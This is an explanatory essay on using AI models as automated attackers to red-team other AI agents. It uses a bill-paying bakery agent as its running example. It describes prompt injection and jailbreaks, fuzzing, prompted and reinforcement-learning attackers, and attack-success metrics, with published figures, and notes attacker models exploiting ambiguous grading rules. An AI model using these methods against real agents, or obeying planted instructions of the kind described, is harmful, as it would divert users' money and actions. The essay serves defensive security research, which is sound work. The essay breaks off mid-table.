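# Should AI models help red-team other AI models' agent deployments?

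## What it means for one AI model to attack another's agent

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Much AI red-teaming has been done by hand, with people typing difficult requests into a model and recording what goes wrong. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes both this manual approach and an automated one, in which AI models or templates generate the attacks and classifiers may grade the results. Companies now use automated attackers against agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service to finish a task for a user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that helps the company find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent before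 criminals use them. Whether this is a good idea depends on how agents, attackers and repairs work, which is easier to follow using one agent as an example.

### An agent that pays bills

Suppose a bakery owner puts an AI agent in charge of the bookkeeping inbox. The agent can search the mail, open attachments, look up past payments and send money from the business account. The owner asks it to pay last week's flour bill. The agent searches the inbox, opens the miller's invoice, reads the amount and account number, and pays.

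Only the owner and the software company that sells this agent have the right to give it orders. The company does so through standing instructions (the "system prompt") that come before every conversation. Everyone else only supplies material for the agent to read, including the miller, the landlord, the electricity company and anyone who knows the bakery's email address. An attacker can therefore put text in front of the agent by sending a message, without a password or a break-in. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) lists other places where outsiders can write, such as web pages, shared documents and comments on software projects.

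*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a language model, processes each output, for example by calling a function the model has picked, and puts the result into the next prompt. The harness is the software around the model that runs this loop and gives the model tools and memory. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness from a "scaffold" of instructions and tool descriptions, but also records a broader usage in which the harness is everything except the model. This section uses the broader sense.

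A deployment is the agent as people use it, including the model and its tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards. Testing the model alone can give misleading results. Suppose the bakery's bank holds every payment above 500 euros until the owner confirms it. An attack that fools the model may then move no money, and someone who tested only the model would report a failure that the bakery can't suffer. Testers can also miss failures this way, because a model that behaves well in conversation may behave badly once it has access to a mailbox. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of harness and model working together. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that a system has all its monitoring and enforcement in place only once it is in users' hands, so findings from testing the full system come after people have started to rely on it.

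### Why refusing is not enough

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. If the bakery's owner talked the agent into forging invoices, that would be a jailbreak. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. It is direct when the text comes through the user's own channel, as when an employee types something that overrides the software company's payment rules. It is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads, such as an email from a stranger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate the two, and distinguishes them by the attacker's goal, which is forbidden content in a jailbreak and control over the agent's actions in a prompt injection. The victim usually differs too. Vassilev and colleagues note that indirect injection often harms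 the user.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records whether an agent that encountered planted text carried out the attacker's task, and whether it finished the user's task. The share of these runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task is the attack success rate, and the share in which it finished the user's task is the "utility under attack".

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, so the attacker's task and the user's task are the same, and refusing it sacrifices no useful work. In the bakery, an agent that stops when it sees a suspicious email also scores A = 0, but the miller goes unpaid, so U = 0 too. The owner wants A = 0 and U = 1, so the agent must read the message, ignore the attacker's part and act on the rest. He and colleagues warn that an agent trained on a single score for the whole run may instead learn to refuse whenever outside text looks odd, which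 lowers the attack success rate but makes the product worse.

The agent also can't disregard all outside text. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the tasks in a well-known test suite by how much the user leaves unspecified. Many of the banking tasks resemble the flour bill, such as paying the bill in a file or reading the landlord's notices and adjusting the rent. For these tasks, the details the agent needs are in text that an attacker might have written.

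These attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, in which content influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever remove the confusion completely. The post advises limiting what a confused model can do, and passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. This rule is sensible for an agent that summarises mail. Applied strictly, though, it would stop the bakery's agent from paying a bill while reading it, which is the job the owner bought it for.

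### Attacker, target and judge

Vassilev and colleagues name three roles in red-teaming by models. The attacker model writes and refines the attacks. The target is the model or agent under attack. The judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether an attack succeeded.

Each test is built around a scenario. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest for human attackers with 41 scenarios, each made up of a harmless user task, a place where the attacker may write, a harmful action to bring about, and criteria for success. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the body of a fake marketing message. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and gives the user no sign of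 having done so. In a scenario for the bakery, the task might be to pay the flour bill, the attacker might control the body of one incoming email, and the harmful action might be a payment to an account that belongs to no supplier. The attacker model drafts the email, the test software places it in a copy of the inbox, the agent runs, and the judge inspects the payment record.

Besides scoring attacks, the judge often gives the attacker feedback. In *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a judge model comments on failed attempts so that the attacker model can revise them, while the benchmark's own checker determines whether the harmful goal was achieved. A poor judge that did both jobs would waste the attacker's attempts as well as make the score less reliable.

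How much the attacker gets to know is a choice the tester makes, and results from different choices don't compare directly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to the model:

- White-box access gives the attacker the model's parameters and internal states, so that it can calculate how a change in the input will move the output.
- Black-box access with scores lets the attacker send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
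- Black-box access to the output alone shows only the finished text.

A stranger writing to the bakery might have less than any of these, since nobody sends them a copy of what the agent did.

An attacker's knowledge of the scenario is separate from its access to the model. Dziemian and colleagues showed their contestants the whole conversation so far, the exact action to aim for and the tools the agent had used, though not the full tool definitions. Real attackers would have to discover these things themselves, so the organisers treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as a forecast of how often attacks happen. Damianakis and Psounis also tell their attacker model the user's task and the harmful goal, but they say only that their numbers favour the attacker, not that they set an upper bound on what attackers outside the test could do. This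 weaker claim seems safer, because even a test that favours the attacker covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

The last distinction is between static attacks, which are fixed in advance, and adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target. He and colleagues note that machine-learning papers also call an attacker "adaptive" for merely knowing which defence is in place, and they coin separate terms for the two meanings. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time across the test scenarios. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop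 it. People led that exercise, so it shows the value of adapting attacks but not of using a model to adapt them. Nasr and colleagues used both people and models as adaptive attackers and got past 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

### How the work differs from other testing

The advantage of a fixed benchmark is that every agent takes the same test. *AgentDojo* (2024), the suite that CAISI used, simulates offices, chat channels, banks and travel agencies, and pairs ordinary user tasks with harmful ones. But Damianakis and Psounis argue that as agents get harder to fool, results from a fixed set of attacks increasingly reflect how outdated the attacks are. An attacker model can reuse a benchmark's scenarios while replacing its stock attacks with new ones.

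Penetration testing, in which hired experts break into a company's computers and report how they did it, is a closer relative. But a penetration test often ends in a definite repair. David C draws a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can write queries so that the database never reads such text as a command, and the attack is now rare on websites. No one has an equivalent for language models, and a filter that blocks one wording leaves endless others. A successful attack on the bakery's agent is therefore more like a sample from a very large set of possible attacks than a single flaw to repair, and the owner would like to know what other attacks are in that set.

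Agent red-teaming starts from an attacker who has a particular goal and can write in a particular place. A general audit of a model's behaviour covers more and often involves no outside attacker. The campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe cover bias, self-harm, and what a model can do in the natural sciences. Anthropic mentions auditing agents that play the user through long adversarial conversations. Such an audit could show that the bakery's model flatters its users or gives bad medical advice without showing how it responds to a hostile email.

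### The case for the practice

The argument for using models as attackers has five premises, and a company can accept some but not others. For example, it might agree that attacker models find plenty of failures but doubt that anyone can repair them.

1. **Agents have more points of attack than people can test.** As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the contrast, a chatbot is exposed to what its user types, whereas an agent may process dozens of tool outputs in one task, and an attacker could control any of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* looks back on a contest with over 250,000 human attempts and still counts covering the "enormous space" of possible attacks among the hard problems. Yet people can test on a large scale when someone organises them, as Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI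 Agent Deployment*, showed with a contest that drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents.

2. **Models find real failures.** The attacker model of Damianakis and Psounis solved more than 70% of the AgentDojo scenarios it attempted. The worry is the word "real", because those inboxes and banks are simulations and the attacker had information that a criminal would seldom have.

3. **What the attacker models miss can be known.** If testers can list the different ways of building an attack, they can check which ones the attacker model has tried and which ones worked. Such a list, however, can only contain what somebody has already thought of, and an attacker model that keeps repeating one successful trick can post a high success rate while leaving most of the list untouched.

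4. **The failures found get fixed.** Developers can train an agent on the attacks that beat it, or change its permissions and safeguards. But when He and colleagues trained one small model against the output of two different attacker models, the attacker with more successes produced the less resistant agent.

5. **The tools do less harm than good.** A defender who finds a weakness first has a chance to act on it, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company keeps apart from its released models so that criminals can't get hold of its skills. Not everyone holds such tools back (Damianakis and Psounis published their code and the attacks it generated), and a program that finds the way into the bakery's account for its owner will find it for a thief as well.

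## How models search for attacks, from fuzzing to trained attackers

Attacker models differ mainly in what they learn from failure. Nearly every first attempt against a well-defended agent fails, and an attacker that learns nothing when the agent ignores its email is only guessing. Software testers faced the same problem decades ago, and some early automated attacks on language models borrowed their method, fuzzing.

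### Fuzzing ordinary software

Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to see what breaks it. Suppose the bakery's mail program opens PDF invoices. A tester gives the fuzzing software a few valid invoices as "seeds". The software picks one, scrambles part of it and opens it in the mail program. If the mail program crashes, the tester has found a bug. If it doesn't crash but runs a part of its code that no earlier file had reached, the software adds the altered invoice to the seeds, because changing it again may reach more new code. The software then picks another seed and repeats the process.

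A black-box fuzzer uses only a program's output, while a grey-box fuzzer also keeps a light record of what happened inside, usually which branches of the code each input reached. With that record, it can distinguish promising failures from useless ones. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) credits OSS-Fuzz, a widely used fuzzing service, with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects.

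Much of an agent's harness is ordinary code. The parts that open attachments or connect to a payment service can mishandle malformed input like any other program, so testers can fuzz them in the usual way and programmers can fix the bugs they find. The model is harder to fuzz because it doesn't crash, and a randomly scrambled email is just nonsense it can ignore. Fuzzing a model therefore requires a way to alter text while keeping it readable, and a sign other than a crash that an attack has worked.

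### From programs to chat models

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used language models both to rewrite prompts and to judge the responses. It started with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a blank for a forbidden question. In each round, the software picked a template, had ChatGPT rewrite it, filled in a question and sent the result to the target model. A small classifier then judged whether the target had complied. The software kept the rewritten templates that worked for use in later rounds and discarded the others. On responses held back for testing, the classifier matched human labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4. It took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half.

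Handwritten jailbreaks take skill and time to produce, and developers can train a model to refuse the ones in circulation. The researchers wanted to solve this problem, and they showed that such training could be shallow. An updated version of ChatGPT refused a template that had worked on its predecessor, but complied once they added some text to the front.

The GPTFuzzer test set had 100 questions about illegal, immoral or toxic matters. On ChatGPT and a small open model called Vicuna-7B, the handwritten templates got an answer to every question. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, all 77 templates failed on 46 of the questions. Starting from the five best templates, GPTFuzzer got answers to all 46, with fewer than 23 queries per question on average. Starting only from templates that had never worked on this model, it still got answers to 21 of the 46 within a limit of 500 queries each. These models are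 long out of date, so the numbers don't describe current ones. But the second result is still a warning about static tests, since a template that scores zero may be a few edits away from one that works.

GPTFuzzer also faced a problem that recurs in almost every later system, which is that the search can narrow too early. A common rule for picking seeds scores each template by its average success so far, plus a bonus if the software has seldom tried it. Yu and colleagues worried that this rule would lead the software to keep rewriting the descendants of an early success while better templates sat unused, so they replaced it with a form of tree search designed to keep the pool more varied.

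### From chat models to agents

An attacker who targets an agent through what it reads has less control and less feedback. GPTFuzzer controlled the whole input and read the whole reply, whereas a stranger who writes to the bakery controls one email among many and may learn only whether the money arrived. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) points out that fuzzing can become random search when the only feedback is success or failure. If the agent ignores 50 emails, all 50 score zero, and the fuzzer has no basis for choosing which to build on.

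AgentVigil has few successful attacks to learn from, so it begins with a larger and better collection of templates, some of which work from the start. It scores each template on its success rate across many scenarios and adds a bonus for succeeding where every earlier template failed. This bonus can keep a template that works in one hard scenario competitive with one that works in ten easy ones.

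AgentVigil's attacks succeeded in 71% of 142 AgentDojo scenarios against an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 38% for the benchmark's handwritten attacks. On 99 scenarios from VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, the figures for an agent built on GPT-4o were 70% and 36%. The search produced only part of these gains. Before any fuzzing, AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded in 63% of the AgentDojo scenarios and 54% of the web scenarios. On AgentDojo, better templates therefore account for 25 of the 33 percentage points gained, and ten rounds of search for the other eight. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, AgentVigil's attacks succeeded in only 3% of scenarios, compared with 12% for the handwritten ones.

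VeriGrey gets a finer signal by recording which tools the agent calls, and in what order. Suppose one email leads the bakery's agent to read the message and pay the miller as usual, while another leads it to look up the landlord's account details before it stops. Neither email moves any money to the attacker, so AgentVigil would score both as failures. VeriGrey would keep the second, because no earlier email had produced that sequence of tool calls. Zhang and colleagues use tool calls because the branches of the harness's code reveal little about what an agent does. The model chooses which file to open, and the same few lines of code run whether that file is harmless or secret. The agent's owner or developer can easily record the tool calls, but a stranger usually can't see them.

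VeriGrey also has a language model rewrite each attack so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the user's own task. Zhang and colleagues tested both ideas on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, allowing up to 100 agent runs per task, and measured the share of harmful goals that the agent carried out at least once. Since AgentVigil's code was not public, they built their own black-box fuzzer modeled on it for comparison.

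| Model behind the agent | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The target model in each row also wrote the attacks, so a low figure may reflect a weak attacker as much as a strong target. Comparisons within a row are more reliable. With GPT-4.1, removing the tool-call signal lowered VeriGrey's rate from 70.7% to 59.6%, and removing the link to the user's task lowered it to 44.0%, so the link mattered more overall. But for the goals that AgentDojo rates as hard, which tend to take more steps, removing the tool-call signal cut the rate by half, from 43.3% to 21.6%. This makes sense because an attack that requires several actions in a row can fail at any of them, and the attacker can't learn which one from a result that only says "failed".

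The team then tested agents that people use. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals against Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and the black-box fuzzer achieved six. Gemini CLI ran on a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The second agent, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that users extend with "skills", small packages of code and instructions that anyone can publish. Zhang and colleagues took ten published skills that security scanners had flagged and whose malicious behaviour would be visible in a test. One of the ten got OpenClaw to misbehave without any changes. After VeriGrey rewrote them, using at most 20 runs per skill, all ten worked when OpenClaw ran on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. Ten skills is a small sample. Nobody ran the black-box fuzzer on them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tool-call signal. The results do suggest that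 an agent's refusal of known malicious skills is weak evidence of how it will treat reworded ones.

### Prompted attackers

Fuzzers change text by fairly simple operations, such as shortening a template or combining two. A prompted attacker is a language model that reads the result of its last draft and writes a better one. PAIR treats this as a conversation between attacker and target. TAP builds a tree of drafts, trying several revisions at each step and dropping the unpromising ones. Both began as jailbreaking methods. AUTOPI's attacker works similarly.

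Such attackers need no training, so a tester can start immediately. But PAIR and TAP learn only from the current scenario. If the attacker spends 40 attempts discovering what kind of email the bakery's agent will trust, it starts the next scenario without that information.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many queries these searches need and how often they succeed. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. The 1,700 test cases covered question answering, document summarising and similar text tasks, without tools. PAIR needed about 44 queries to the target per case and succeeded in 16% of cases on average. TAP needed about 48 and succeeded in 11%. A third method, which searches with a ready-made list of strategies, needed 114 and succeeded in 21%. All three used a small attacker model with 4 billion parameters, so these figures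 don't establish the limit of what prompting can do.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, so the model retains what it learns in each scenario. The attacker writes a batch of attacks, the test software runs the target on each, and each attack scores 1 if the harmful action happened and 0 if not. Several of the systems below compare each score with the batch average and adjust the attacker to write more attacks like the above-average ones. If two emails in a batch of ten succeed, the average is 0.2, so those two score 0.8 above it and the other eight score 0.2 below. If all ten fail, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the batch. AgentVigil has the same problem, which researchers call reward sparsity, and the designs differ mostly in how they address it.

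**RL-Hammer** trains an attacker model against an easy target and a hard one together. The attacker can learn from tricks that work on the easy target, and some of them also work on the hard one. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Its attacks succeeded in none of the test cases against GPT-4o or GPT-5 before training, and in 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5 afterwards.

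Those figures come from InjecAgent, a simple benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools of a simulated office or bank, the rates were 51% for GPT-4o and 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues also gave the agents the same harmful tasks as if the user had asked for them, and the agents completed only 63% and 40% of them. Some attacks on AgentDojo may therefore have failed because the agent couldn't do the task. Those failures are poor evidence of security, and the same attacks may succeed as agents improve.

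**AutoInject** can learn from failed attacks because a second model compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used this method to train a very small attacker, with 1.5 billion parameters, separately for each AgentDojo scenario, running the agent at most 260 times per scenario. The attacker succeeded in 58% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% against GPT-4.1-nano, but only 11% against GPT-5-nano. It succeeded in 13% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that test covered only banking scenarios, and the service the team used to access the model added an extra filter. The best handwritten templates succeeded in between 2% and 24% of scenarios against the same four models.

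The comparisons help most where success is rare. On the banking scenarios, removing them lowered the success rate against GPT-5-nano from 36.6% to 25.0%. Against GPT-4.1-nano, the rate started at 97.7% and fell by less than three percentage points.

AutoInject also rewards the attacker when the agent completes the user's task. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 80% without an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, though keeping the best of up to 260 runs may also have favoured runs in which the agent happened to do well. Either way, the bakery's owner would see that the flour bill had been paid and have no obvious reason to look further.

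**PISmith** addresses two problems that arise when successful attacks are rare. The attacker may keep repeating the few attacks that worked, or it may learn too little from them because failures are far more common. Yin and colleagues push the attacker to vary its attacks and give rare successes extra weight, then relax both measures as it improves. They trained it against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 100 question-answering examples. Over the 1,700 text cases, a single attack from PISmith then worked 87% of the time, against 48% for RL-Hammer with the same starting model and data.

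Results on agents were more mixed. On AgentDojo, PISmith's single attacks succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 64% against GPT-4.1-nano and 24% against GPT-5-nano. PISmith had trained on some of the benchmark's office scenarios, so these rates partly measure how well it does on familiar scenarios. With ten attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 38% of scenarios against GPT-5-nano. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success in every scenario, that figure would have been about 94% (1 − 0.76¹⁰). So the successes must cluster in certain scenarios, while this attacker fails in many others even after repeated attempts. Adding scenarios from a second benchmark to the training raised the figures to 52% for single attacks and 75% for ten attempts, which suggests that narrow training was a large part of the problem.

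**Slingshot** attacks by talking to the agent rather than planting text in its files or mail. In the bakery's case, the miller's ordering agent might try to talk the bookkeeping agent into doing something its owner would forbid. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) tested the attacker against an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B. The attacker had no tools and saw only the target's replies and a summary of the target's tool use. On 41 tasks it had not trained on, with 100 attempts at each, the attacker succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same attacker model without training.

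The contrast is partly built in, since a task entered this test only if an untrained attacker succeeded in at most 6% of attempts. Still, an increase to two in three is large. The attacker learned to send short, command-like messages rather than the elaborate persuasion Nellessen and Kachman had expected, and an attacker limited to a single message did nearly as well as one with three turns. The same attacker succeeded in at most 1% of attempts against GPT-5 Nano, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick.

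### What training costs

Training takes many queries, but a trained attacker can then use far fewer on each new case. Yin and colleagues counted the queries to Meta-SecAlign-8B for all 1,700 text cases, with ten attempts per case for the trained attackers:

| Attacker | Queries in training | Queries per case | Total | Success rate, single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0 | 48 | 82,110 | 11% |
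| PAIR | 0 | 44 | 74,460 | 16% |
| RL-Hammer | 30,000 | 10 | 47,000 | 48% |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 87% |

PISmith seems to need the fewest queries here because it trains only once and the test was so large. At these rates it needs fewer than PAIR only beyond about 440 cases. A small firm with 50 scenarios would need about 2,200 queries with PAIR and 15,500 with PISmith, though PAIR would probably find far fewer successful attacks. AutoInject doesn't benefit from a larger test in this way, because it trains afresh for each scenario. At 260 runs for each of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, it would need nearly 250,000, less whatever it saves by stopping early after a success. Queries to an agent also cost more than queries to a chat model, since each may involve a dozen steps. Wen and colleagues name the number of queries as RL-Hammer's main limitation, and add that a provider may notice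 the traffic and ban the account. This risk matters less to a company that tests its own model.

### Attackers that keep notes

A trained attacker stores what it learns in its parameters, so people can't read it, and the lessons may apply only to the target it trained on. OpenAI's GPT-Red addresses the second problem by training against many different defenders, at great expense. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a prompted attacker that instead records what it learns in a library of strategy files. Each file describes a kind of attack, the targets and tasks it suits, examples, and the conditions in which it has failed.

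For each scenario, one model picks up to three relevant files from the strategy library. The attacker model gets ten tries, and it reads these files along with notes on earlier scenarios in the same test suite and the history of its attempts so far. When the suite is finished, another model reviews the results, adds new strategies and narrows the claims made for strategies that worked less well than expected. The library therefore improves even when every attack fails, whereas a trained attacker may not improve after a batch of failures.

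The designers built the library on four GPT and Claude models, then tested PIMiner on nine models, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker. The tests used 30 AgentDojo scenarios and 21 from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. These are the shares of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts worked, for four of the nine:

| Model behind the agent | Contest scenarios | AgentDojo scenarios |
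|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |

There are too few scenarios for small differences to mean much, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 reflect one success in each suite. But the gap between Opus 4.5 and the other models is far too wide to be chance. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5.1 was used to build the library, so PIMiner attacked them with strategies it had learned elsewhere. The library also helps other attackers. When PIMiner's designers added it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks and GPT-4o-mini as the target, success on the contest scenarios rose from 14% to 52%.

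On AgentDojo, PIMiner roughly matched PISmith's published results within ten attempts, doing better against GPT-5-nano (53% versus 38%) and worse against GPT-4.1-nano (63% versus 81%), although PIMiner was tested on only a sample of the scenarios. Its designers say that querying the targets while building the library costs about $20, whereas the 10,000 or so queries of a typical reinforcement-learning run could cost over $100 on a model such as GPT-5. The $20 excludes the attacker model, which they assume the tester already pays for through a subscription. PIMiner's default attacker is a frontier model, while PISmith's has 4 billion parameters, so the cost of the much larger attacker may offset part of the saving on queries.

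## What counts as a successful attack

PISmith's two results against GPT-5-nano, 24% for single attacks and 38% within ten attempts, are both attack success rates. The term has three common meanings:

- The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which the attacker's one final attack succeeds.
- The rate within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to k attempts succeeds.

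Suppose a tester sends the bakery's agent ten different emails in each of ten scenarios. Nine emails work in one scenario, one works in another, and the other 90 fail. The success rate is 10% per attempt and 20% within ten attempts, because two of the ten scenarios have at least one email that works. If the tester enters only one email per scenario, the success rate per scenario could be 0%, 10% or 20%, depending on which emails the tester picks.

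*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested two versions of the TAP search against an agent built on GPT-5. One tailored its attack to each scenario, and the other looked for wording that would work in many. Their success rates per attempt were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.7%, but within four attempts the tailored attacks succeeded in about 14% of scenarios and the general ones in 30%. Each attempt was a complete search with many queries to the agent, so "attempt" also needs a definition. GPT-Red likewise tries out drafts on its target before submitting a final attack, so one scored attack may depend on many unscored ones.

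### How small chances add up

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.05% of attempts against an agent succeed, or one in 2,000, an attacker has about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, and over 99% in 10,000. Attackers can easily send that many emails, so a tiny success rate per attempt doesn't show that the bakery's money is safe.

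Real attempts are rarely independent, and an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. It is too high when the risk is concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose 5% of scenarios have a 1% chance of being broken per attempt and the rest can't be broken. The average chance is still 0.05%, which gives an estimate of 39% of scenarios broken after 1,000 attempts at each, but only the vulnerable 5% will break, even after 10,000 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models chances that vary more smoothly across requests, in which case the share of requests still unbroken falls as a power of the number of attempts. If that power is one half, for example, cutting the share to a tenth takes about 100 times as many attempts.

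The sum is too low when the attacker learns from its failures. OpenAI found that a prompted attacker model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack between queries than when it used the same number of queries as independent tries. A second attempt adds nothing, however, if the tester resends the same email to an agent that always responds identically. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

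Comparisons between attacks can be worthless when the attacks are allowed different numbers of tries (k). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first was credited with the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second with a single response. Given 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time. They also put 160 unaltered requests to an old Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

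For the bakery's owner, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds matters most, because a single theft does harm. A developer who has just repaired the agent also needs to know how reliably the attack worked before the repair. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten clean reruns are weak evidence that the repair worked. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability directly, by counting an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed.

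### Attacks a real outsider could make

The miller can write anything in an email, but can't edit the bank's payment records or the software company's standing instructions. An attack that depends on changing those things isn't a valid test of the inbox, however often it works. Rewarding an attacker model for success gives it an incentive to find such shortcuts.

OpenAI lets GPT-Red edit only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, such as a downloaded market report. GPT-Red may change part of a web page but not how the agent's search tool works, and it can't edit the file where users keep their instructions for the agent. Programs and models automatically reject invalid attacks, such as those whose text doesn't fit the tool's usual format, and these attacks get no reward in training. If the attacker replaces an image the agent needs, the new image must preserve the facts required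 for the user's task. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and merely ask for a translation, since the reply would give the user nothing new. OpenAI considers these checks highly effective, but its assessment was qualitative, so it's hard to say how many invalid attacks get through.

An attack can stay within all these limits and still exploit a badly written test. In one of OpenAI's examples, the standing instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Few people would call this a security failure, and OpenAI describes such ambiguous cases as common tricks of its attacker models. It also uses a collection of them as one of its tests of how well models resist attack. A model may score better on that test partly because it is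 better at guessing what an unclear rule means.

Some tests also count harmless behaviour as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities that the earlier study of jailbreaks had treated as forbidden. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. The jailbreak study had reported its highest success rate, over 80%, in this category.

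### Checking what the agent did

Attacks on agents are easier to judge than attacks on chatbots, because many agent failures leave a record. A program can look up whether the bakery's money went to the wrong account without interpreting any prose, but it has to be written to check the right thing.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. By this rule, every payment the agent made to the miller in the bakery would count as a theft. When Shaw rescored the records of 258 attack runs by what the agent had done with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The benchmark also failed to show agents the planted text in 39 of its 43 attacks, but the software still counted those runs as trials.

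These faults can make an agent look weaker or stronger than it is. Attacks on one open model had a reported success rate of 62.8%, which fell to 0% in the corrected test. The model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 scenarios and never followed it. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is secure, because the attacks were static. The sample is also small. With no successes in 43 independent trials, a true success rate of nearly 7% would still be within the usual 95% margin.

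### When a model is the judge

Some failures leave no such record. If an agent omits an urgent message from its summary, a person or model has to read the summary to detect the failure. Large tests usually use a model for this. Two measures describe the judging model's errors. Precision is the share of its "success" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of successful attacks that it catches.

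*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with those of humans on 596 chatbot responses. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) tested judges for a contest in which attackers tried to get coding models to write malicious code or explain how to do harm. The TAP experiments described above compared a model's verdicts with AgentDojo's checks of what the agent had done.

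| Judge | What it judged | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Chatbot responses | 83.5% | 97.4% | *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* |
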